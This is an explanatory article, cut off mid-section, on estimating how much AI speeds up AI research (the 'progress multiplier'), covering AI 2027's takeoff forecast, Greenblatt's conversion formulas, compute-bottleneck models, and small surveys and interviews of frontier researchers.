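# Expert estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research today

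## What the progress multiplier measures

The AI research and development progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes when researchers use AI than it would without AI. Staff at AI companies use AI models to write code, set up experiments and look for errors. If that help lets a company find in one month the improvements that would otherwise have taken two, its progress multiplier is 2.

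The progress multiplier matters most to people who forecast an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing some specialists' work to far exceeding people at everything. Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so forecasters need to know how strong that loop already is. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how the loop might run. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to superintelligence in late 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave each stage of AI capability its own progress multiplier and used these multipliers to calculate how long the takeoff would last.

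### One research project

Suppose a team at an AI company wants to improve the text the company trains its language models on. The team suspects that filtering out more low-quality pages would let a model learn the same things with less computation.

If the team is right, the result is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement that comes from better methods. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, defines software progress as a fall in the computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability, and includes data filtering as an example. A filter that lets the company match its last model with 10 percent less computing power fits this definition. The company can also use as much computing power as before and get a more capable model.

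Training compute is the computing power used in the training run that produces a model. A company can improve its models without any new ideas by buying more chips and training on a larger scale, but that improvement does not count as algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed about half of AI progress to increased training compute and about half to better algorithms. Forecasters put both on one scale, called "effective compute". METR (2025), an organization that tests AI systems, defined it for a panel of forecasters as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match a newer model while still using the older model's algorithms.

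To find out whether its filter works, the team has to train models on the filtered text and compare them with models trained on the unfiltered text. The computing power for these tests is experiment compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at a leading company, in which most of the chips are used for the big training run and the research teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that do well go on to larger tests, and the best are used in the big run.

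An early takeoff model by Lifland, set out in *Pseudocode for the model*, splits an experiment into design, software design, programming, running time and analysis. The split matters because AI may speed up only some of these steps. Suppose, for illustration, that one round of the filter project takes ten days: two to design the test, three to plan and write the code, four to run it and one to study the results. An AI that makes the planning and coding three times faster cuts the round to eight days, a speedup of 1.25x. Even with instant coding, the round would take seven days, a speedup of about 1.4x. Waiting for results is a constraint in real research too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic change worked among the bottlenecks that AI benchmarks miss.

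Critics of fast-takeoff forecasts often make a general version of this argument by citing Amdahl's law, which says that the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole process. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept part of the argument but reply that AI can also improve the choice of experiments. If an AI picked tests that each taught the team twice as much, research would go twice as fast even if no test finished sooner. How much the bottlenecks limit research is therefore a large empirical question. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* presents an economic model in which the acceleration of any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

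### The exact definition

Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier measures how much faster the leading AI project would make algorithmic progress with post-2024 AIs than without them. They assume the project doesn't significantly increase its training compute in either case. If the project would need five weeks without these AIs to match one week of progress with them, the multiplier is 5.

The wording leaves the baseline unclear, because the description of the second condition rules out all AI help while the question rules out only AI from after 2024. On a literal reading of the question, the comparison team keeps its 2024 chatbots and code-completion tools. In a companion paper, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give Jurkovic's guess that the AI of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster. On that guess, a multiplier of 1.5 relative to 2024 tools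 would be roughly 1.55 to 1.95 relative to no AI. For estimates close to 1, the choice of baseline could affect the multiplier more than the speedup from AI released since 2024.

An appendix settles what else stays the same:

- **AI as material.** The team without AI may still use models in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a "static role". It can generate training text with them, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or run experiments on them. It may not let them choose, write or improve the experiments.
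- **Staff and chips.** Both conditions assume the workforce and computing power that OpenBrain would have had if earlier growth had continued without automation.
- **Training compute.** The largest training run may grow by about 1 percent at most, just enough to try out new algorithms.

The rule about staff measures every real company against a fictional one. Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted it because, if the baseline were a company's actual workforce, dismissing programmers it no longer needed would sharply raise its multiplier even if its AI hadn't changed. They call their rule the least bad solution they found.

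The progress multiplier excludes training compute because feedback through software is faster. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once to train a better AI, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. As a result, the multiplier overstates how much AI speeds up AI progress as a whole. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in the scenario, overall progress speeds up only about fivefold, because the half that comes from compute continues at its usual pace.

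### What a multiplier means in calendar time

At a multiplier of 1.5, researchers make as much algorithmic progress in twelve months as they would have made in eighteen months without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the fictional company OpenBrain this value for early 2026. At 1.1, researchers make a little over thirteen months' worth of progress in twelve months, a difference few people would notice. At 10, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

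All of these figures compare a company's progress with AI to what it would be without AI at the same moment, with the same discoveries still to make, rather than comparing this year with an earlier one. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If human researchers halved that cost every year and AI then raised the multiplier to 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only for a few weeks or months. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the accelerated research would run out after 18 to 37 days.

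In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the group's original timelines model had used the progress multiplier incorrectly. The model treated a 2x multiplier as doubling the rate of software progress, without accounting for the remaining improvements being harder to find. Lifland now calls the quantity "AI software R&D uplift" and describes it as an instantaneous speed.

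Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned multipliers to four milestones in the takeoff itself. The fourth column below converts each multiplier into the time a company would need to make one year's worth of unaided human progress. The last column gives their median estimate of how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or additional training compute.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time for a year's progress | Human-only time to the next milestone |
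|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | About 10 weeks | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all of the best human AI researcher's work | 25 | About 2 weeks | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | About a day and a half | 95 years |
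| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | Under 4.5 hours | – |

The forecast divides the last column by the multiplier. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a step that would take people three years. If AI makes them five times faster, the step takes three-fifths of a year. In the simulation, the multiplier also rises between milestones, which shortens each step further. The median path from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes about four months. The whole path to superintelligence takes about a year, although the median human-only times add up to more than a century.

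These multipliers are judgments, and some are rough. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, then asked what a company could do with that speed if its experiment compute stayed the same. It could use all its chips on the most urgent project for a while (a gain of 1.5x to 3x), run smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x), waste fewer runs on bugs (1.2x to 2x) and test more variables at once (1.1x to 1.5x). They lowered the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share blind spots. The product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5 and called a guess.

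The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters thought that was too high and preferred two calculations based on small surveys of researchers, which gave 26 and 24. They then derived the 250 and the 2,000 from assumptions about how much further skill at choosing experiments can rise. Other forecasters find the resulting takeoff fast but reasonable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which models the same feedback loop differently, places the forecast toward the fast end of its own range and gives a probability of roughly 20 percent to anything faster.

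The forecast expected a superhuman coder, meaning AI that outdoes the best human coders, to raise the multiplier to 5. A company at 1.2 has nearly all of that acceleration still ahead of it, while a company at 4 would already be getting most of it. A higher multiplier today also brings the forecast's later milestones closer, because Lifland and Jurkovic let the pace of progress rise from its current level to the superhuman coder's level as AI improves.

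### Why the number has to come from judgment

Calculating the multiplier requires knowing how fast the same research would go without AI, which the observed pace of progress doesn't show. According to estimates used in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), software improvements alone double the efficiency of training compute about every 4.5 months. That pace includes whatever help AI now gives. Without AI, the same doubling would take 5.4 months if the multiplier is 1.2 and 18 months if it is 4. The observed trend is consistent with both, and no lab runs a duplicate of its research without AI for comparison.

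Counting a lab's output does not directly measure how much AI speeds up its research. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) pointed out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. To estimate a researcher's speedup from the code count, Kwa had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and add an economic model of how coding combines with other work. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agreed with the result.

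Randomly assigning who may use AI would give better evidence, and researchers can do this for individual tasks, but such experiments have become hard to staff. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who worked at METR when the interview was recorded, told Lifland that METR could no longer really measure uplift because no one wants to give up AI. Lifland had hoped to base future forecasts on measured uplift. Even a successful trial would measure only how quickly people finish tasks, not how much slower a company's research would go without AI if it had the same chips, the same backlog of ideas and a staff that had never reorganized its work around AI.

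Forecasters therefore ask people for an estimate. A researcher who answers has direct experience of the past week's work with AI, but has to imagine the same week at a hypothetical company without it. The researcher can only base this on memories of earlier work, when the models were smaller and the open problems were different.

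## How the wording of the question changes the answer

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimates that engineers at leading AI companies would need perhaps 3 to 20 times as long to do their current work without AI. He also estimates that they would give up their AI tools if they could instead work about 1.6 times as fast. Both estimates describe the same engineers, in the same month, with the same tools. Two people who agree about everything that happens at a company can therefore differ by a factor of ten on its AI speedup if they answer different questions.

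### Four measures of one team's week

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff estimated their productivity gain from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 4x. Greenblatt responded with Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which distinguishes four possible meanings of such a number.

The team that wants to filter its training text can have a different value for each. Suppose it has ten people who work 40 hours a week, 400 hours in all. In one week with AI they spend:

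- 200 hours choosing tests, reading results and meeting, where AI saves them no time;
- 100 hours on code the project needs, which would have taken 300 hours by hand;
- 100 hours on extras, such as a dashboard for every experiment, which would have taken 1,000 hours by hand. Without AI the team would never have made them. It finds them about as useful as 100 hours of its ordinary work.

| Measure | What it compares | This team |
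|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to achieve as much | 1.5x |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI, to achieve as much | 2x, by the team leader's guess |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer the same week's work would take without AI | 3.75x |
| Share of work done by AI | The fraction of the work that AI produced | 95% of lines of code |

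The 3.75x figure is the easiest to calculate. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 200 + 300 + 1,000 hours, or 1,500 hours instead of 400. But 1,000 of those hours are for extras that nobody would have spent that long on. Greenblatt expects this bias wherever people have adapted to AI, because they move toward tasks where it helps most, including tasks of lower value. They also take on work they lack the skills to do without AI. If nobody on the team could have built the dashboard without it, there is no finite answer to how much longer the dashboard would have taken.

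Researchers who measure time savings face the same problem. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, but only for tasks on which people used the agent. For the imagined team, the same method would leave out the 200 hours of meetings and thinking and give 6.5x. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for software engineers and treats its result as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

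Serial labor acceleration measures the value of the work done. The team's week was worth 600 hours of ordinary work (200 + 300 + 100), and dividing that by the team's 400 hours gives 1.5x. The team would do equally well without AI if everyone did everything, including meetings and thinking, 1.5 times faster. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) similarly distinguished value gain from speed gain. Because serial labor acceleration depends on value, bad code lowers it. Greenblatt finds AI-written code generally sloppier and less well understood than human code, though easier testing prevents some errors. If such problems reduce the value of the team's week by 40 hours, its serial figure falls to 1.4x, while the other figures in the table could stay the same.

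For parallel labor acceleration, the team leader estimates how many people at normal speed would match ten people at 1.5 times normal speed. Fifteen people could supply the 600 hours, but they would usually achieve less, because they have to explain their work to one another and some steps can't start until someone else finishes. If the leader thinks it would take twenty people, the parallel figure is 2x. The same AI help therefore gives a higher parallel figure than serial figure, and anyone who reads a parallel 2x as a serial 2x overstates the help.

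The share of work is the hardest to convert into a speedup. If AI writes 95 percent of the code, engineers write only a twentieth of it themselves, but they are less than 20 times as productive because they still have to instruct the AI, check its work and do the rest of their job. Some of the code also exists only because AI made it easy to write. In another post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90 percent of the code. The share depends on the unit too. Measured in hours of work by hand, AI replaced 1,100 of the team's 1,500 hours, or 73 percent. The share of code can understate AI's contribution, since it leaves out help such as spotting a flaw in a test before the team wastes a week on it.

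### From faster people to faster research

Experiment compute also limits research, so none of the four measures is the progress multiplier. Greenblatt converts serial labor acceleration into the progress multiplier in two steps.

The first step goes from labor to research. Suppose everyone at a company worked four times faster and the company also had four times the experiment compute. Research would then go four times faster, at least at that moment, before good ideas became harder to find. If only the people speed up, the gain must be smaller. Greenblatt's guess at how much smaller is:

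**research speedup = (labor speedup)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45**

The exponents add up to 1, so four times as much labor and compute gives four times the research. When compute stays the same, its factor is 1, and a 4x labor speedup gives a progress multiplier of 4^0.55, or about 2.15x.

The second step converts the research speedup into a speedup of overall AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. In this calculation, AI help speeds up only the algorithmic part. If that part goes 2.15 times as fast and the rest keeps its old pace, overall progress speeds up by about 1.75x. Greenblatt's own estimate of the labor speedup at Anthropic at the time was 1.55x, which by the same steps gives about 1.27x for research and 1.18x overall.

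Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also considers a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the remainder going to compute. The table shows how each choice affects overall progress.

| | Labor exponent 0.3 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall progress with 1.55x labor | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| Overall progress with 4x labor | 1.3x | 1.75x | 2.1x |
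| Labor speedup needed for 2x overall | 21x | 5.3x | 3.7x |

With a labor speedup of 4x, AI progress is about a third faster or more than twice as fast, depending on the exponent. The last row matters because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of overall progress. According to Greenblatt, reaching that threshold in the AI Futures Project's model would take a labor speedup of around 8x.

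The share of progress that comes from algorithms also affects the result, though less. If that share is half, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed, 4x labor gives about 1.6x overall instead of 1.75x. In an earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt credited software with only two-fifths of progress but assumed that scarce compute held research back less. Under those assumptions, a labor speedup of 3x made software progress 2.5 times faster and overall progress 1.6 times faster. For the same labor speedup, Greenblatt's newer formula gives 1.8x for research and 1.55x overall, and the overall figures nearly agree only because the two changes in assumptions offset each other.

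Many apparent disagreements disappear once both sides use the same step of this calculation. Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output that researchers there achieved about 2.8 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic had said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa thought the two statements were probably about different quantities. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8x increase in what researchers achieve makes research only 1.77x as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take an increase of about 3.5x. The 1.77x speedup in research then makes overall progress about 1.5x as fast.

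Estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers need an extra reduction first, because engineering is only part of the labor that goes into research. Greenblatt estimated that the 1.6x engineering speedup accelerates overall progress by 1.15x to 1.2x.

One way to judge which exponent is closest is to look at how companies divide their spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard economic result that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. Taken at face value, this would put the labor exponent near 0.3. But the estimate covers the cost of particular models rather than all research spending, and pay buys extra researchers,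 who are worth less than the same increase in everyone's speed. The exponent for speed should therefore be higher than the share of pay, by an unknown amount.

Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute and measure what they achieve. Since that is expensive, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If Greenblatt's formula held for extra researchers as well as faster ones, the answers would be about 1.46x, 1.37x and 2x, with the first two multiplying to the third. If managers' first two answers multiplied to much less than their third, that would suggest each input is of little use without the other.

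### When compute sets a ceiling

Greenblatt's formula is what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. It sets no limit on the speedup, so it implies that fast enough researchers could make research go a thousand times faster with the same chips. Some economists and forecasters doubt this, because the researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

Their usual alternative is a function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Its extra parameter, ρ, sets how well one input can replace another. At ρ = 0, the function is the same as Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is below zero, each input limits what the other can do, so research speed has a ceiling however much labor a company adds. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculated this ceiling for a company where labor and compute currently matter equally. It is about 30 times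 today's speed at ρ = –0.2, about 6 times at –0.4, and 2 times at –1.

Economic studies of other industries put ρ between about –1.2 and –0.15. Davidson thinks –0.2 to 0 is more likely for AI research. Most of the studies measured what happens when a factory hires more workers, so they are weak evidence about what happens when researchers get smarter or think faster. AI research also has two features with no real equivalent in manufacturing. Better researchers can learn more from smaller experiments, and every gain in algorithmic efficiency lets a company run more experiments on the same chips.

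Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, start from the opposite case, an imaginary AI company with the usual amount of compute but far fewer researchers and much less time to work. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a company with a huge staff of fast automated researchers to make much more. Otherwise, today's companies would have to be, by coincidence, just at the point where extra labor stops helping.

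Data from AI companies hasn't settled whether research labor can substitute for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted a CES function to data from four companies. When they measured research compute directly, labor and compute appeared to be good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, a shortage of either labor or compute appeared to limit progress.

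Most of this dispute makes little difference to estimates of today's speedup. The next table varies only ρ, keeping Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute and his two-thirds share for algorithms. Each entry is the speedup in overall AI progress.

| | 1.55x labor | 4x labor | 40x labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.2x | 1.8x | 5.4x |
| ρ = –0.2 | 1.2x | 1.7x | 4.0x |
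| ρ = –0.4 | 1.2x | 1.6x | 3.0x |
| ρ = –1 | 1.2x | 1.5x | 1.8x |

The choice of function makes no visible difference at 1.55x and matters less than the choice of exponent at 4x, but it matters a great deal at 40x. Anthropic made a claim in roughly that range when it estimated that doubling overall progress through this kind of help would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Greenblatt objected that if Anthropic's 4x meant serial labor acceleration, ten times as much would do far more than double progress. In the table, 40x labor fails to double progress only at ρ = –1, the harshest case. Anthropic may be assuming a very severe compute bottleneck, or its 4x may not have meant serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

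### Compared with what

Each of these measures compares work with AI to work without it, but "without AI" can mean several things. Greenblatt asks respondents to imagine having no AI assistance, or only AI from 2020. These are nearly equivalent because the AI of 2020 could do very little of a researcher's job. Greenblatt's earlier post instead compared with the AI systems publicly available in January 2023, which included the first version of ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of the progress multiplier allows either no AI or the AI of 2024 as the baseline.

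You can convert a speedup from one baseline to another by dividing. Suppose the filtering team's serial speedup is 1.5x compared with no AI, and a year ago it was 1.25x. Compared with last year's tools, the team's speedup is 1.5 ÷ 1.25, or 1.2x. A researcher who has used AI every day for two years may well think of last year's tools when asked about working "without" the new model, and would then answer 1.2x, while a colleague who imagines having no AI would answer 1.5x.

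The estimate is smaller still when the baseline is the previous model. Cunningham and colleagues needed an estimate of this kind to judge whether AI progress could keep accelerating through its own feedback, without any growth in staff or chips. By their rough calculation, it could if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching between the two would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive. To see how close the company might be to that threshold, they used its staff's estimate of 4x, though they thought it very likely too high. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, it equals a compound gain of about 9 percent per point. An employee could therefore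 say, without contradiction, that AI has quadrupled their output and that the latest upgrade added about 9 percent.

Forecasters sometimes measure acceleration against the past pace of progress instead of the pace without AI. For its 2025 panel, METR defined a 3x acceleration as two years in which effective compute grows by as much as it had in an earlier six-year period. Growth in chips and staff can produce such an acceleration even if AI contributes nothing. In an example from Kwa, a company's compute grows eightfold over two years while AI raises its researchers' output to 3.5 times what it would be unaided. Under Greenblatt's formula, ignoring the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, research then moves about five times faster than at the start but only twice as fast as it would at the same moment without AI. A comparison with the past can also hide AI's contribution. If improvements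 become twice as hard to find and AI doubles the research effort, progress continues at its old speed and the comparison shows no acceleration.

Even "no AI" is hard to imagine consistently, because companies use AI models to make other AI models. In a discussion below Greenblatt's earlier post, one reader pointed out that companies train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, by using other models to generate data and judge answers. Without those other models, a company might be unable to train a reasoning model this way even if its staff worked twice as fast. If "no AI" is taken literally, those models would then already be worth more than a 2x labor acceleration, although they did little that anyone would call research. Greenblatt replied that the measure should include only work that employees would do or typically do themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland's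 exception for AI in a "static role" serves the same purpose.

The reader replied that the narrower definition could also miss a speedup. A future model might be mediocre at the tasks researchers do now but extremely good at mass-producing practice tasks for training other models. If those practice tasks made the next models much better, AI progress could speed up sharply while the measured labor acceleration stayed below 2x.

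## Interviews and small surveys of frontier researchers

While preparing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project asked a few researchers at leading AI companies to estimate the progress multiplier. Eli Lifland reported the result in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the scenario. In late 2024, four researchers had given a median estimate of 1.15x, relative to having no post-2022 AI. Lifland's own best guess was about 1.1x.

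The question was "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" It was about the respondent's whole company, not the respondent's own work. The question was optional, and the rest of the questionnaire was mainly about how much the best researchers outperform typical ones. This seems to be the survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe in their takeoff forecast. They sent that survey to friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Eight of these friends estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. About half that number answered the question about AI.

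In an online discussion in spring 2025, Lifland listed the five individual answers: "1.05-1.1", 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. They came in between November 2024 and March 2025, mostly in November. The lowest was the most recent and came from someone who had left frontier research. The median of the five is 1.2x, or 1.25x without the former researcher. Whichever single answer is left out, the median is never exactly 1.15x, so the two reports don't quite match. The gap between 1.15x and 1.2x is as large as the entire speedup that *AI 2027* assumed for December 2024.

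### Why Lifland thought the answers were too high

Lifland thought that even these modest answers probably overstated the multiplier, because people tend to confuse faster labor with faster progress. Researchers notice how much sooner their code is ready, but the question was about the company's algorithmic progress, which also depends on experiment compute and data. Lifland expected respondents to lower their estimates too little for this, and answers to other questions suggested that at least two of them had missed the distinction altogether. They had filled in a form, so nobody had discussed the question with them. METR had a related difficulty in its larger 2026 survey, noting that people find the value of their work harder to think about than their speed.

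Greenblatt's formula shows roughly how much this confusion could matter. If a respondent's 1.2x was really a labor speedup, research went only about 1.1x as fast (1.2^0.55), which is also Lifland's best guess. If the respondent had already allowed for compute, 1.2x needs no correction. The form had no question about reasoning, so it's impossible to tell from the answers alone which respondents had allowed for compute.

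### The dispute over 1.05x

Lifland listed the answers in reply to a reader who thought *AI 2027* badly underestimated the current speedup. The reader estimated it at around 2x, based largely on conversations. One researcher, originally a physicist, often got two to ten times as much done with AI, and the head of an 80-person engineering company said that engineering was no longer a bottleneck. Others in the discussion were skeptical. One pointed out that heads of software companies have investors to impress, and another that people sometimes became ten times more productive by changing how they worked long before they had AI.

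After seeing the survey, the reader thought 2x was probably too high, but asked why the *AI 2027* forecast started at 1.05x when frontier researchers had already put the multiplier at about 1.2x in November 2024. A side panel on the *AI 2027* website gave the multiplier as 1.05x for December 2024, 1.13x for April 2025, 1.21x for August and 1.30x for December.

Lifland wasn't sure exactly how the group had arrived at that number. The authors had probably estimated it mostly on their own and used the survey as a rough check, and they hadn't spent much time on the early values. On AXRP, Lifland similarly described the takeoff forecast as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning, not a calculation they had copied into the story. Lifland nevertheless thought 1.05x and the survey were compatible, for three reasons:

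- The survey compared with no AI from after 2022, but the side panel with no AI from after 2023. The panel's figure should therefore be lower.
- Respondents had probably adjusted too little for the difference between labor and progress.
- The authors gave weight to their own views as well, since they had thought about the question for longer than the respondents had.

The first reason, the change of baseline, can't explain much of the gap. It could turn 1.2x into 1.05x on its own only if the AI released in 2023 had made progress about 14 percent faster, and Lifland said it hadn't been particularly useful. The second reason can explain more. If the whole 1.2x was a labor speedup, Greenblatt's formula lowers it to about 1.1x, which leaves only about 5 percent for the AI of 2023 to explain. But this assumes that the typical respondent made no adjustment at all.

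The reader's first guess was that compute and other limits would remove no more than half of the gain, but going from 1.2x to 1.05x removes three-quarters of it. Lifland replied that the correction should be an exponent instead of a percentage cut. The exponent that turns 1.2 into 1.05 is about 0.27, just below the lowest value that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible. The reader accepted this correction for respondents who had not made one themselves, but not for those who had, and worried that shrinking a 20 percent speedup to 5 percent after seeing the answers might hide an important signal. Lifland said he would adjust less if respondents had to explain how they got from labor to progress and the survey counted only those who clearly understood the difference.

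Lifland and the reader disagreed less about what a new survey would find. The reader offered to bet that a repeat would give a clearly higher result, but Lifland declined because a median of at least 1.33x sounded about right to him. He expected a new survey to overstate the multiplier as well, so he was not conceding that it had reached 1.33x. He also predicted that people outside frontier research would report higher speedups, because their work uses less compute, more often starts from scratch and sometimes takes less expertise.

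### What so few answers can support

If the respondents had been a random sample of frontier researchers, the median opinion of all such researchers would fall between the lowest and highest answers about 88 percent of the time with four answers and about 94 percent with five. Lifland's five answers run from about 1.05x to 2x, so even an ideal sample of this size could barely distinguish a company whose research AI hardly affects from one whose research it doubles. The average also depends heavily on one person's answer of 2x, without which it falls from about 1.35x to about 1.18x.

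The respondents were friends of forecasters who expected a fast takeoff, not a random sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers at frontier companies have an incentive to emphasize AI's contribution, and that the companies keep the most informative data to themselves. The choice of respondents and their incentives would both tend to make the answers too high, so they don't easily explain why four of the five were 1.3x or less. The answers could also be too low. The reader suggested that the forecasters had talked mostly to the very best researchers, who may gain less from AI or be reluctant to admit how much they gain.

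The survey is therefore some evidence that AI had not doubled research speed by late 2024, but it is far too weak to distinguish a multiplier of 1.05x from one of 1.2x. That difference matters to forecasters because a company already at 1.2x in December 2024 would have been about eight months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule.

Most of the answers also predate Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so they can serve as a baseline but not as an estimate for 2026. Asking the same people the same question again would be useful even if they misread it. As long as each person misread it the same way both times, a rise in the answers would still show that the speedup had grown.

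### Five researchers with 900 times the labor

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whom the interviewers knew through their professional networks. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as capable as the original and 30 times as fast, which would multiply the company's labor by 900. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent pace, and the copies would run on additional chips.

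In each interview, the researcher first chose a past project that had taken at least a month, estimated how long it would have taken with the copies, and said what would have kept it from going even faster. For each bottleneck, the interviewers asked whether the extra labor could get around it. They then asked how long it would take, with the copies, to make the overall AI progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. The table shows the answers as speedups.

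| Researcher | The past project | 3 to 5 years of normal progress | 10 years or more of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2x to 2.5x over 10 years, 3x over 30 |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x | – |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly much more | – | 20x over 60 years |
| 4 | 10x | 10x | 2.5x to 3.3x over 10 years |
| 5 | – | 3x | 5x to 10x over 10 years |

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labor would not bring an enormous speedup. Small experiments stood to gain more than large ones, because most of the time they take is spent writing code. But some methods work only at large scale, so small experiments can't always replace large ones.

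The researchers disagreed widely about how much more research extra labor could get out of the same compute. Researcher 5 thought removing every bug would make the experimental part of a project 5 percent faster, while researchers 3 and 4 said 2x to 5x. The lowest estimate of the speedup to a whole project from allocating people and chips better was 5 percent, and the highest was 10x to 100x.

Their answers also depended on how the interviewers divided up the question. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who used the interviews in their takeoff forecast, calculated that the direct estimates of overall progress had a geometric mean of about 5x. When they multiplied each person's estimates for fewer bugs, better experiments and the other separate gains, the average was 14x. The separate gains may overlap, and some applied only to part of a project, so the two figures needn't agree exactly. But they differ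 by almost a factor of three, which is a reason for caution about any single number researchers give for a situation they can't observe.

Forethought didn't ask how much AI was already speeding up research, so the interviews don't give a current estimate. They are more useful for judging how much a labor speedup accelerates progress, on which Lifland and the reader disagreed. The researchers estimated that overall AI progress would be about 2 to 20 times as fast. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress and only that part speeds up, as Greenblatt assumes, research itself would have to go about 2.5 to 29.5 times as fast. Counting the copies' speed but not their number gives a labor speedup of 30x, so the labor exponent in Greenblatt's formula would be between about 0.27 (30^0.27 is about 2.5) and almost 1. With those exponents, a labor speedup of 1.2x makes research about 1.05 to 1.2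 times as fast, roughly the range the survey left open.

This calculation is rough. Counting the additional copies would lower the exponents. But if compute caps research speed, it holds back a company whose staff is 30 times faster much more than one whose staff is 1.2 times faster, so the exponent for today's speedup would be higher. The interviewers also thought their sample best represented researchers who expect relatively fast progress over the next decade.

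### Studies of what researchers expect

Two larger interview studies asked researchers how they expected automation to progress. In one, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. He found them through publications, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, and the others included graduate students and people at open-source projects. Owen asked them to describe their daily work and predict how AI would change it over the next five years.

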